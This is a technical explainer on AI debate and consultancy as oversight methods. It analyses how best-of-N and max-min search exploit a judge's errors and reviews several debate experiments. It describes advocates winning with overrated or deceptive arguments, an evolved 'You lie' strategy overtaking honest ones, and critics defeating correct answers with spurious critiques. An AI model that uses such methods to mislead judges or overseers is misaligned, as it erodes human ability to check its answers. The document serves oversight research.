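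Suppose one argument in a hundred contains a trick that makes the judge overrate it by 0.1, and the judge rates all other arguments correctly. Then ε is only 0.01. But if the trick is enough to beat the honest arguments, an advocate that writes a hundred arguments will play one with the trick 63% of the time. The judge's average error would be 0.001 in a test on ordinary arguments, and the advocate's search raises it 63-fold, to 0.063.

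With the best choice of N, the bound is about (C·ε²)^(1/3), while the best method that samples and scores arguments can get down to about √C · ε. If C is 20 and ε is 0.01, these are roughly 0.13 and 0.04. Huang and colleagues also construct cases where best-of-N loses about √N · ε, so a tighter analysis could not remove the growth with N.

Whether sampling more answers improves accuracy depends heavily on the judge. Huang and colleagues had four reward models each choose among 8,192 answers per problem on GSM8K. Selection by the smallest, with 1.4 billion parameters, made accuracy 5.6% worse than that of a single sampled answer. Selection by the largest, with 7 billion, made it 13.1% better.

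### Win rate, expected quality and truth

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a kinder verdict by changing the measure. They use the win rate, which is the probability that the selected argument is truly better than an ordinary one from the same advocate, with ties counting half. They measure the judge's error to match: δ is how often the judge gets a comparison between two ordinary arguments wrong. Apart from constants, the regret in win rate is at most

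N · δ · log(1/δ) + a shortfall that shrinks as N grows,

where the shortfall reflects the chance that N samples contain nothing good enough. They also prove that no method limited to sampling and scoring can guarantee a substantially better compromise between the two terms. They therefore describe best-of-N with a well-chosen N as optimal up to constants, although their upper bound has an extra logarithmic factor.

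This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues. Their bad cases for best-of-N depend on rare arguments whose quality differs greatly from the judge's estimate, and the win rate doesn't measure the size of a difference in quality. Suppose search finds an argument 1 point better than usual 90% of the time and one 50 points worse the other 10%. The win rate is 90%, but expected quality drops by 4.1 points. If the worse argument is a dangerous falsehood that the judge found irresistible, we would miss the harm we wanted to detect by looking only at the win rate.

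When arguments are simply sound or unsound, the two measures agree. If the selected argument is sound with probability a and an ordinary one with probability p, the win rate works out to

1/2 + (a − p)/2.

Raising the share of sound arguments from 60% to 80% gives a win rate of 60%, and any method that does better on one of these measures also does better on the other. Huang and colleagues likewise expect well-tuned best-of-N to be close to optimal when answers are either right or wrong. For such questions, there is little theoretical reason to prefer a more sophisticated selection rule over best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

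"Optimal" here means that other methods can't guarantee much more with the same judge, and with a poor judge the guarantee may be very weak. If the judge gets 5% of comparisons wrong and N is 16, the first term of the bound is already 2.4 before constants. Since a win rate can't exceed 1, the bound then guarantees nothing. With an error rate of 0.1%, the term is 0.11. Both guarantees also depend on what counts as truly better. Sriraman and Block mostly consider tasks where this means whatever human raters or a strong model prefer. If those raters make the same mistakes as the judge, a high win rate shows that the advocate is persuasive, but its argument may still be false.

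Both results also rely on a well-chosen N, and an advocate rewarded for the verdict has no reason to choose it. Its expected score never falls as N grows, so it will search as much as its compute allows unless whoever runs the debate sets a limit. The problem is worse when the advocate's assigned answer is false, because every argument it could make then supports the wrong conclusion, whatever N is, and extra samples can only make the case for that conclusion more convincing.

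## One advocate or two under the same search budget

Suppose Bob, who is defending Venus, now has an opponent, Alice, who defends Mercury before the same judge. Both use best-of-N with the same N, and the judge picks whoever scored higher. Bob's search still finds arguments that the judge overrates, but Alice's search raises the score he has to beat.

### Which side gains more from searching

Let μ_T and σ_T be the mean and standard deviation of the judge's scores for arguments on the true side, and μ_F and σ_F the same for the false side. If the scores are normally distributed, a side's best argument has an expected score equal to its mean plus M_N times its standard deviation, where M_N is again the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. Subtracting one side from the other gives

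expected margin for the truth = (μ_T − μ_F) + M_N · (σ_T − σ_F).

Only M_N depends on the search budget. A bigger budget therefore favors the side whose scores are more spread out, because that side can improve more on its average argument.

Suppose Alice's arguments average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, and Bob's average 52 with a standard deviation of 6. Without search, Bob leads by 2 points on average. If each picks the best of three arguments, Alice leads by 1.4 on average. Her lead grows to 5.1 with 16 arguments each and 8.0 with 100. If we swap the standard deviations, Bob's lead grows from 2 points without search to 12 with 100 arguments each. So an opponent with the same search budget doesn't remove the problem of the upper tails.

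Search can help the true side even when both sides' scores have the same spread. Suppose both standard deviations are 10, and true arguments average 55 points while false ones average 50. The true side's best argument then scores 5 points higher on average than the false side's, however many arguments each side searches. But the score of the best of many arguments varies less than that of a single argument, so a 5-point advantage decides more of the debates. The true side wins 64% of them with one argument each, 75% with 16 and 80% with 100.

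All of this assumes equal budgets. If Alice wrote three arguments in the last example and Bob wrote 100, Bob would lead by 11.6 points on average.

### A lone advocate and a fixed bar

In consultancy, the judge has no second case for comparison, so it has to decide whether the one it heard is good enough. In effect, it applies a threshold that doesn't rise when the consultant searches harder.

Experimenters usually assign the consultant the true answer half the time and the false answer the other half. If it wins a share w_T of verdicts with true answers and w_F with false ones, then

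judge accuracy = 1/2 + (w_T − w_F)/2.

The consultant's overall win rate W is the average of w_T and w_F. When W is above one half, w_T and w_F can differ by at most 2(1 − W), so accuracy is within 1 − W of 50%. A judge that sides with the consultant 90% of the time can be right at most 60% of the time, however good the consultant's true arguments are. This limit doesn't apply to debate, because two debaters of equal skill always split the verdicts evenly.

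The table uses the same arguments as before, with average scores of 55 and 50 and standard deviations of 10. The consultant's argument has to score above 52.5, which is the best threshold for a judge that hears ordinary arguments.

| Arguments written by each advocate | Consultant wins with true answer | Consultant wins with false answer | Accuracy in consultancy | Accuracy in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
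| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% | 64% |
| 3 | 94% | 79% | 57% | 68% |
| 16 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 50% | 80% |

Raising the judge's bar to account for the search would improve accuracy. With 16 arguments, the best bar is about 69 points, and accuracy would be 68%, which is better than without search, so most of the damage comes from keeping the bar fixed. But setting the best bar requires knowing N and how the scores are distributed, whereas an opponent with the same search budget raises the bar automatically. An opponent also cancels any leniency that applies equally to both sides. If the judge overrates every argument by 5 points, a consultant clears the bar more often, but the margin between two debaters doesn't change.

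The bar can depend heavily on the wording of the judge's instructions. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), several lone AI judges scored the same 1,920 candidate programs and picked the best of 16. Whether their approval exceeded the programs' unit-test results depended on whether the instructions were lenient or strict.

### Hidden stories and verified quotations

Khan and colleagues compared one advocate with two in 2024, using models now several generations old. The questions were about science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time answered correctly but fewer than half of those with 45 seconds did. Each debate set the correct answer against the most tempting wrong one.

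The advocates could read the story but the judge could not. When an advocate quoted a passage, a program checked whether the words appeared in the story and labeled the quotation verified or unverified. The judge had instructions to trust only verified quotations. Debates lasted three rounds, with both sides writing at the same time. Each debater could write up to 150 words per argument and a consultant up to 300, so that the judge read about as much either way.

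For best-of-N, GPT-4-Turbo acted as a preference model and scored each candidate argument. Its prompt was similar to the judge's and, like the judge, it had no access to the story. It scored each argument against a placeholder opponent who only insisted on being right. Some advocates also used critique-and-refinement, in which a critic who could read the story wrote several critiques, the preference model picked the most helpful one, and the advocate revised its argument. Critique-and-refinement made advocates more persuasive, but not as much as best-of-N did.

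With GPT-4-Turbo advocates using best-of-16, the AI judge was right 76% of the time after a debate and 54% after a consultancy. It was right 48% of the time when it saw only the question and the two answers, and 92.5% when it could read the story. Human judges scored 88% after debates, 78% after consultancies and 60% with no advocate.

Khan and colleagues tested how the judge's accuracy changed with the debaters' persuasiveness. They built 20 debaters from four language models, with different amounts of best-of-N and critique-and-refinement, and used a tournament to give each one an Elo rating, as in chess. Debaters earned higher ratings when they argued for correct answers, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive ones. When each debater then argued against a copy of itself on a separate set of 400 questions, the judge was more accurate with the more persuasive debaters.

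In consultancy, by contrast, consultants with wrong answers improved more than those with right ones as N rose, and the judge became less accurate. Part of this decline follows arithmetically from a high win rate, since a 100% win rate means 50% accuracy. Khan and colleagues included that endpoint as an extra data point when they fitted their trend line.

To test whether search had only found quirks of GPT-4-Turbo, Khan and colleagues also had Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the debates. Neither model's preferences had been used to choose the arguments, so a benefit that depended on those quirks should have disappeared. Both judges were less accurate than GPT-4-Turbo, but their accuracy still rose with the debaters' ratings. Human judges also did worse with two low-rated debaters than with the best-of-16 version of GPT-4-Turbo as the debater.

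### How much of the trend came from search

The 20 debaters differed in both underlying model and search, and the model was the strongest predictor of persuasiveness. A better model may understand the story better, which would help the judge even without search. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, point out that Khan and colleagues don't directly report how N affects accuracy in debate. In Khan and colleagues' data, ratings rise with N and accuracy rises with ratings, though perhaps less so among the strongest debaters. Arnesen and colleagues likewise call the relationship ambiguous for models at the level of GPT-4. For GPT-4-Turbo, persuasiveness stopped improving beyond 16 samples, possibly because Khan and colleagues made the sampling more random at 32.

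One of their measurements also seems to contradict the margin formula. The preference model's probabilities varied much more across the 16 candidates for the debater with the wrong answer than for the debater with the right one. Taken at face value, this wider spread should have let the debater with the wrong answer gain more from search.

The correct side's smaller spread may be an effect of the probability scale, because probabilities bunch together near 1. In one example from Khan and colleagues, two arguments for the same answer received probabilities of 0.9998 and 0.954. These differ by less than 0.05, but their log-odds differ by about 5.5. Going from 0.3 to 0.7 is a much bigger change in probability but changes the log-odds by only 1.7. The correct side could therefore have the smaller spread in probabilities and the larger spread in log-odds. Scores against a placeholder are also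 an imperfect guide to scores against an opponent who argues back, so the spreads that mattered in the actual debates remain unknown.

### When nothing is hidden from the judge

Khan and colleagues made their judge weaker than the debaters by hiding the story from it. They had earlier tested debate on ten standard benchmarks, with GPT-4 as both debater and judge and nothing hidden from the judge. Debate beat the best single-model method on only one of them.

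Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic, science and questions with images, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater. Debate beat consultancy with assigned answers on every task, but a consultant that has to argue for the wrong answer half the time is easy to beat. A judge that answers alone is a harder baseline. On text tasks with nothing hidden from the judge, debate gave judges of intermediate strength a small benefit or none, and it made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate as a judge.

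In these experiments, going from one sample to best-of-4 seemed to make debaters more persuasive but didn't noticeably change judge accuracy. Every debater rated was more persuasive with the correct answer than with the wrong one. This advantage grew slightly with persuasiveness on hidden-text tasks, but there was no clear trend on the others. The debater's own model compared the four arguments directly, whereas Khan and colleagues used a model that imitated the judge. A replication on grade-school mathematics problems, with seven debaters and four judges, found no rise in accuracy with persuasiveness either.

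Kenton and colleagues also tested a consultant that picks its own answer, which is closer to how people would use such a system. The consultant picked correctly on 88% of hidden-text questions, 84% of other text questions and 71% of questions with images. If search lets this consultant win every time, the judge's accuracy matches the consultant's instead of being 50%, and the judge contributes nothing. In the experiments, the judge was about equally convinced whether the consultant had picked the right answer or the wrong one. With an opponent, the judge rejected far more of the wrong picks, but also more of the right ones.

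Adding a second advocate may also make a judge less careful. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested debate on programming and logic problems that the judge could see in full, and found no gain for two of the five pairs of models. In those two pairs, the judge checked the proposed answer for itself much less often after a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's disagreement as evidence instead of a claim to verify.

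### Heavier optimization on the same kind of story

Khan and colleagues' AI judge made consultancy look especially bad because it agreed with consultants too readily. According to Arnesen and colleagues, it agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, which alone limits its accuracy to 60%. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* makes the same criticism.

Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned their judge partly to avoid this problem. They also trained their advocates, 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, instead of giving them more samples to choose from. The fully trained consultant won only about half its verdicts, up from 36% before this training, so the ceiling on accuracy was no longer a constraint. Even so, training the advocates raised judge accuracy by 4 percentage points in debate and made no detectable difference in consultancy.

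Over the course of training, debaters came to quote 96% more words from the story, while consultants came to quote 70% fewer, although the second change was barely significant. Nearly everything a consultant quoted in its second speech repeated its first. When an untrained GPT-4o judged the same advocates, its win rates correlated with the original judge's at 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. This suggests that the consultants were learning what worked on one particular judge.

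Arnesen and colleagues also tested how much of the difference was due to having two sides. Averaged over training, a judge that heard one consultant was right 68% of the time. Scoring a consultant for each answer separately and comparing the scores, which is the situation the margin formula describes, raised this to 72%. Accuracy was 75% when the judge read both consultants together and 77% in a debate, where the advocates could answer each other. Seeing both cases therefore accounted for most of the gain. The judge was just as accurate in single-round debates, where nobody could reply, as in debates with two rounds.

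*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) searched over debating strategies instead of individual arguments. The search started with 35 short instructions in seven families, including rationality, emotional appeal and deception (one instruction was just "You lie"). Debaters using these instructions competed in debates about hidden stories. In each generation, the search dropped the less persuasive half of each family, and a language model wrote new variants of the rest.

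After 20 generations in one setting, the correlation between a strategy's Elo rating and judge accuracy on new questions was 0.89. This includes all seven families, one of which Reedi and colleagues bred to be unpersuasive, which probably makes the correlation look stronger. In another run, rationality outperformed the other families for most of the evolution, but deception overtook it in the last two generations. So a strong overall correlation between persuasiveness and accuracy doesn't rule out deception winning. Reedi and colleagues advise against optimizing for persuasion alone.

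### Why the truth may have had more room

Checkable quotations plausibly explain the good results with hidden stories. A correct answer usually has passages that support it, and a debater that writes more arguments is more likely to find them. A debater with the wrong answer has to rely on passages taken out of context. Khan and colleagues found that searching debaters did use more verified quotations. They also found that in 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the correct debater chose its evidence poorly, often when the story contained a decisive passage, so it still had room to improve. Removing quotations made the AI judge less accurate, and showing it only quotations made it more accurate than showing it the usual mixture.

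Debate can beat consultancy without this help, at least with human judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people about COVID-19 claims. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and went from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised human accuracy by 16 points, while consultancy left it about where it started, at 48.75% compared with 51.25%. But neither study compared larger search budgets with smaller ones.

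Honesty training is another possible explanation. Developers had trained all these models to be honest, among other things, and Khan and colleagues found that debaters arguing for wrong answers often conceded. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports a related effect in its title. This effect gives an advantage to whichever answer the model believes, whether or not it is true.

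However, search should reduce that head start. If 30% of a debater's drafts conceded the point, it would concede in 30% of debates without search but in under 1% with best-of-4, because all four drafts would have to concede. Khan and colleagues suggest a similar effect in consultancy, where optimization had more room to improve arguments for wrong answers because their models already argued well for correct ones. Honesty training can therefore help explain why judges did well overall, but it doesn't explain well why accuracy rose with search. A model without that training might start with a smaller advantage for the truth, but neither Khan and colleagues nor Kenton and colleagues tested one.

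Results from such small values of N may not hold at larger budgets. Suppose true arguments score 5 points higher on average than false ones, with standard deviations of 10 and 11 respectively. Accuracy in debate rises from 63% with one argument each to about 66% with 16, so someone who tested only up to 16 would conclude that search helps. But the false side's slightly wider spread eventually outweighs the difference in averages, and with more than about two million arguments each, the false side would win most debates. If the spreads differed more, the reversal would take far fewer arguments.

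*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* uses search as a stand-in for training debaters. It found that, with some judges, choosing among just ten samples was enough for a debater to exploit the judge.

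## Searching against the opponent's best reply

Best-of-N rates an argument as if no reply would follow. Khan and colleagues' experiments included a placeholder opponent, but it never raised an actual objection. A debater can instead plan for its opponent's most damaging reply.

Let J(a) be the judge's score for an argument a on its own, and J(a, c) its score after the opponent replies with c. Best-of-N looks for the highest J(a). A debater that searches one reply ahead looks for

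max over a of ( min over c of J(a, c) ),

which means the argument whose lowest score over all replies is highest. In the debate about the planets, this max-min search would have led Bob to open with the NASA literature, which would have ended at 0.3, instead of the striking figure that ended at 0.1.

An overrated argument now succeeds only if no available reply corrects the judge. For a false argument to lose, the opponent must find the reply that exposes it, and the judge must rate that reply highly.

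### Replies can exploit the judge too

Part of the judge's error stays the same whatever the opponent says. If the judge gives 5 extra points to any argument that contains a number, Bob keeps those points after every reply, and max-min search favors arguments with numbers just as best-of-N does.

The rest of the error changes with the reply, and the optimizer's curse works in the opponent's favor. Suppose an argument deserves 60 points after any of 16 replies, but the judge's error varies from reply to reply with a standard deviation of 8 points. The lowest of the 16 scores averages 45.9. If every argument loses the same 14 points, the ranking doesn't change. But if the standard deviation is 3 points for one argument and 12 for another equally good one, their lowest scores average 54.7 and 38.8. So max-min search avoids arguments that the judge scores erratically, whereas best-of-N favors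 them. Avoiding these arguments helps if they tend to be weak, but it also penalizes a correct argument that is hard to follow.

Some replies mislead the judge, which is worse than adding noise. Suppose 5% of the replies a critic might write to a false argument expose its flaw, and 1% of the replies to a true argument make no valid objection but still persuade the judge. If the critic writes M replies, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^M against the false argument and 1 − 0.99^M against the true one.

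| Replies written | False argument loses | True argument loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 40 | 87% | 33% |
| 400 | nearly 100% | 98% |

The gap between the two is widest at about 40 replies. Beyond that, the critic gains mostly by defeating true arguments, and at 400 replies its success is almost no evidence of who is right. Critics can learn such attacks in training. In *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, critics won with harsh, spurious critiques, although the proposals still became more accurate.

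Letting the proposer answer gives some protection. The debaters are then playing for

max over a of ( min over c of ( max over r of J(a, c, r) ) ),

where r is the rebuttal, and a hollow critique works only if no rebuttal exposes it. But someone has to speak last, and nobody can correct the judge's errors about the last statement.

### Revealing a digit pixel by pixel

Irving and colleagues tested this kind of search in 2018 with images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole image, and the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one nonzero pixel, meaning one on the pen stroke, until the judge had six, or four in a shorter version. They had to report each pixel accurately but could choose misleading ones.

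The judge was a small neural network trained to recognize digits from randomly chosen pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 48.2% with four. Irving and colleagues froze it before the debates began, so it was never trained on pixels that a debater had picked in order to win.

Before each move, the debater ran 10,000 rollouts of Monte Carlo tree search. Each rollout chose pixels for both sides in turn until the debate was complete, and then the judge scored the result. To decide which pixels to try, the search used a formula from the Go program AlphaGo Zero, in which a pixel's bonus for being rarely tried is

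c · P · √n / (1 + m).

As before, n is the number of visits to the position and m is the number of visits to the move, which here is a pixel. The constant c is 1, and P is 1 divided by the number of nonzero pixels. With 100 nonzero pixels and 2,500 visits to the position, an untried pixel has a bonus of 0.5, and a pixel tried 49 times has a bonus of 0.01.

The debaters had full access to the judge, and every rollout ended in a real verdict, so they didn't need a value model. The search was still approximate, because an image with 100 nonzero pixels has about 1.2 billion sets of six pixels.

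| Pixels | Who moves first | Honest player wins, liar not committed | Honest player wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

### Why the liar has to commit

In the last column, the liar had to name its digit before anyone revealed a pixel, and the judge compared only the logits of the two claimed digits. Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted a win for the liar if any lie succeeded. When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit, the judge picked the most likely of all ten digits, and the liar won if that pick was wrong.

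When the liar has to commit to a label, the honest player can choose evidence against that label. If the image shows a 4 and the liar has claimed a 9, the honest player can reveal pixels that distinguish a 4 from a 9. Without commitment, it has to defend the 4 against all nine alternatives with the same two or three pixels, and the liar can switch from 9 to 7 if the revealed pixels start to look more like a 7.

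The increase to 88.9% in the committed game depends on the debaters choosing different pixels for different lies. Reducing the judge's options from ten digits to two would not be enough by itself. For any fixed set of pixels, the true digit beats all nine lies exactly when it has the highest of the ten logits, so with random pixels and a liar free to use the best of nine lies, the judge would still be right only 59.4% of the time.

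Taking the liar's best result from nine games also favors the liar, who sometimes wins by luck when the search is imperfect. Irving and colleagues reduced this effect by averaging three runs for each lie. Without the averaging, the honest player won 87.7% of the time with six pixels and 83.8% with four.

Moving second helps either player. Without commitment, the honest player does 17 points better with four pixels and 14 points better with six when the liar moves first. With commitment, the difference is only about 3 points. Irving and colleagues explain that if the first player had a winning strategy, the second could copy it by ignoring the previous move on each turn. The second player also reveals the last pixel, so its opponent cannot put that pixel in context.

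When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge's mistakes were scattered over many pairs of digits. The lies that survived debate were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is probably because players can reveal only nonzero pixels. An honest player could disprove an 8 by revealing an empty pixel where an 8 would have a stroke, if the rules allowed it. Almost any part of a 5 that it can reveal would also fit an 8. More rollouts wouldn't help, because the search tree doesn't contain the reply that would correct the judge.

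### Averaging does almost as well

The 2018 experiment compared debate with random pixels but not with a lone advocate. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* adds that comparison in a game small enough to solve exactly. The judge sees four of an image's 36 cells, which gives 58,905 possible selections. The judge is again a frozen network trained on random selections. A lone advocate names a class, such as a digit, and shows the four cells that best support it. In a debate, an opponent chooses two of the four cells to lower the judge's score for that class, and both sides play perfectly.

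The experiment uses three image collections: MNIST, FashionMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR10 (color photos). Each also has a "whitened" version, with the simplest statistical differences between classes removed. The first two columns below show the judge's accuracy without an advocate, and the last two show how often the advocate named the true class.

| Images | One random selection | Average over all selections | Lone advocate, full search | Advocate with opponent, full search |
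|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| MNIST, whitened | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR10 | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR10, whitened | 31.0% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

To weaken the search gradually, the advocate picks at random from its best k options instead of always taking the best one. At the weakest setting, it names the class with the highest average score over all 58,905 selections, which gives the second column. As its search gets stronger, the lone advocate's accuracy falls on all six sets of images, by 3 to 23 points. With an equally strong opponent, accuracy stays roughly level.

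So the opponent prevents most of the damage from search but adds little else. Even at its best setting, debate beat the plain average by less than 3 points. The post concludes that the opponent mainly keeps the advocate away from rare selections that fool the judge. Debate's advantage also disappeared when the judge learned from selections made by searching advocates. On MNIST, a judge that learned this way and also saw the advocate's claim was right 94.4% of the time with a lone advocate and 93.3% to 94.1% of the time in two-turn debates.

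Averaging works here because four random cells are usually informative. It wouldn't work as well for a question about a book, where four random lines would rarely contain the answer. A searching debater can find the relevant lines, and the image experiments largely leave out this advantage over random evidence.

Strengthening only the opponent made the advocate's claims slightly more accurate in the two-turn games on all six sets of images. But it made the judge less accurate at naming the class from the revealed cells, half of which the opponent had chosen to mislead it. When we use debate to select or train a proposer, the accuracy of the proposals matters most. If critiques lower the scores of correct and incorrect proposals equally, the judge will reject more correct proposals, but the ranking of all the proposals will stay the same.

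### Nested best-of-N in a small tree

Arcadia Alignment, a research group studying debate as a training method, applied max-min search to language models in 2026. Its method, nested best-of-N, generates a large pool of solutions to each question and a pool of critiques for each solution. The judge scores every pair of solution and critique. The researchers can then calculate the effect of a smaller or larger search by either side without generating anything new.

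The calculation needs the chance that best-of-n would choose each item. If draws come with replacement from a pool of K, and rank K is the player's favorite, the chance of choosing rank r is

(r/K)^n − ((r − 1)/K)^n.

For best-of-2 in a pool of three, the chances are 5/9 for the favorite, 3/9 for the middle item and 1/9 for the worst.

Suppose a proposer has three solutions, of which only A is correct, and a critic has three critiques of each. Each score is the judge's estimate of the probability that the solution is correct.

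| Solution | Score with no critique | Scores after each critique | Value with ordinary critic | Value with best-of-2 critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.5 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| B (wrong) | 0.8 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| C (wrong) | 0.6 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

An ordinary critic is equally likely to use any of its critiques, so the solution's value is the average of the scores they lead to. A best-of-2 critic draws two critiques independently and uses the one that leads to the lower score. Against B, it uses the critique that leaves the score at 0.1 with probability 5/9, and one of the two that leave it at 0.9 with probability 4/9, so B's value is 5/9 · 0.1 + 4/9 · 0.9 ≈ 0.46.

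The proposer then applies best-of-2 to these values. With no critic, A ranks last, and the proposer chooses it 1/9 of the time, or 11%. With the ordinary critic, A ranks second and is chosen 33% of the time. With the best-of-2 critic, A ranks first and is chosen 56% of the time, because this critic uses a strong critique of B that the ordinary critic doesn't use often enough.

The same procedure can go wrong if the critic finds a persuasive falsehood. Suppose A's third critique describes a bug that doesn't exist, and the judge's score for A drops to 0. With the best-of-2 critic, A's value is then 0.28, which is below B's, and A's share falls back to 33%. If the critic always used its strongest critique, A would rank last and its share would again be 11%.

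### Coding, puzzles and proofs

Arcadia Alignment generated 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all of them and was instructed never to concede in a critique or rebuttal. The judge was usually Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open model. It answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether the solution was correct, and its score was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

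The 28 questions, ten of them on coding, came from LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles that require working out a rule from example grids) and miniF2F-Lean (theorems to prove in the language of the proof checker Lean). The team chose questions that Sonnet solved sometimes, but no more than 60% of the time, so that better selection could improve the results.

With no critic, accuracy on the coding questions fell as the proposer's search against the judge grew from one solution to 20, although the judge's approval of the solutions rose. On ARC-AGI, the same search against the same judge raised accuracy by about 20 points.

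On coding and Lean questions, adding an ordinary critic made the proposer win less often, but its winning solutions were more often correct. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further on coding and ARC-AGI, bringing it close to the maximum. On Lean, the rebuttal lowered accuracy, and the proposer's win rate rose more steeply with search. The rebuttals could have persuaded the judge to dismiss valid objections, since it only read the proofs and couldn't run them through Lean.

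The critiques and rebuttals might have helped only because they added text, and thus computation. In a control experiment, the proposer could think for as long as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate still did better on coding and ARC-AGI, but extra thinking did better on Lean. Searching against the judge still lowered the accuracy of the proposer with extra thinking in two of the three domains.

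Elasky and Nakasako had less success with debate on coding and ARC-AGI questions. Their debaters wrote each round of speeches simultaneously, using either one sample or the best of four. Judges' verdicts were not meaningfully more accurate than in consultancy. But this result is about the accuracy of the verdicts, which can stay the same or even fall while the proposer's solutions improve.

### A stronger critic made little difference

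Arcadia Alignment found that replacing the ordinary critic with a best-of-10 critic made a negligible difference to average accuracy in all three domains, even though max-min search should benefit from a stronger critic. Optimizing the rebuttals also made a negligible difference in all three. On the coding questions with a rebuttal, a stronger critic seemed to help a little once the proposer was searching hard, but the uncertainty was too large to tell.

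The overall pattern was similar with other debaters and judges, and with 30 randomly chosen questions that Sonnet answered correctly only some of the time. It also held on the coding questions when the judge could reason before answering.

This doesn't show that critic search is useless. If the proposer considers only two solutions, even a perfect critic can't help when both are wrong. A little critic search barely changes the ranking of solutions, and a lot makes the estimates noisy. For example, best-of-10 puts 18% of its weight on the most damaging of 50 critiques, and its weights are about as concentrated as equal weights on only ten critiques. With ten coding questions, a modest benefit could easily go unnoticed. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that the proposers may not have searched hard enough to start exploiting the ordinary critic, which is when a stronger one would be most useful.

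The averages also don't show how results differed between questions. A stronger critic helped on five of the ten coding questions, where it was better at finding inputs that broke the program, and hurt on one where it couldn't find any.

One of the questions where it helped was how long a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped graph with N arms, each M points long. The proposer guessed the formula N·M·(N·M + N − 1) because it matched the sample answer. A weak critique tested it on two arms of length 1, calculated that the right answer was 6, and concluded that the formula, which also gives 6, was accidentally correct. The judge still gave the proposer a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique calculated 4 for the same case and declared the formula wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

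The formula is wrong, but so are the calculations in both critiques. The correct answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the end of one arm and an average of four more to reach the end of the other. The search selected the critique whose mistake happened to create a mismatch. A similar mistake in a critique of a correct program could produce a convincing false refutation.

On the question where a stronger critic hurt, the program had to find the cheapest combination of two kinds of machine that could process a given number of items. It used a shortcut that works only if the cost falls steadily to a minimum and then rises steadily. Because machines come in whole numbers, the cost can rise and fall more than once. The strongest critique pointed this out, but the program handled both of its worked examples, and it gave no support for its claim that some larger case could go wrong.

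One of the critic's examples becomes a counterexample if the target is raised from 6 items to 9. In that example, one machine processes 2 items and costs 3, and the other processes 3 items and costs 4. For 9 items, the program returns a cost of 13, although three of the larger machines would cost 12. Even the strongest critique missed this case. When no critique contains decisive evidence, searching for the lowest judge score selects for whatever else lowers it, such as confidence or a long list of supposed flaws, which a critic can use just as easily against a correct program.

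The critics may have been weak partly because the team turned off Sonnet's reasoning to save money, so critics had to start writing before they had worked out where the flaw was. They often made several false accusations before reaching a real one, which gave the judge evidence that they were unreliable. A critic that could reason privately might benefit more from search.

### Many critiques or the worst one

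An ordinary critic in these experiments is stronger than it would be in a real debate, because its value for a solution is an average over 50 critiques, and the judge in a real debate would read only one. A follow-up comment on Arcadia Alignment's post therefore compares averaging the judge's scores with keeping only the lowest, using the same number of critiques for both. Averaging had a large effect, while selecting the most damaging critiques added very little, except on coding questions with a rebuttal. According to the comment, this kind of aggregation beats simple majority voting by about 20 points.

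The small tree shows how this can happen. Suppose B's second critique had lowered its score to 0.6 instead of 0.9. If the judge read one random critique of each solution and the proposer chose the solution with the highest score, it would choose A half the time, counting a tie as half. Averaging over all three critiques would give A 0.60 and B 0.53, so the proposer would always choose A. A critic that searched for the most damaging critique would lower B's value further, but the proposer would already be choosing A without that search.

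Something similar happened with the images, where averaging over random selections did nearly as well as a perfect opponent. Adversarial selection should matter more when the decisive objection is rare, because an average over 50 critiques gives a single good one only 2% of the weight.

Arcadia Alignment also warns that best-of-N may miss problems that appear in training. Best-of-N chooses among solutions to one question at a time, so it can't develop a trick on one question and reuse it on others, as a trained debater could. The team also tested only a few questions and didn't check how much the results depended on the debaters' instructions.

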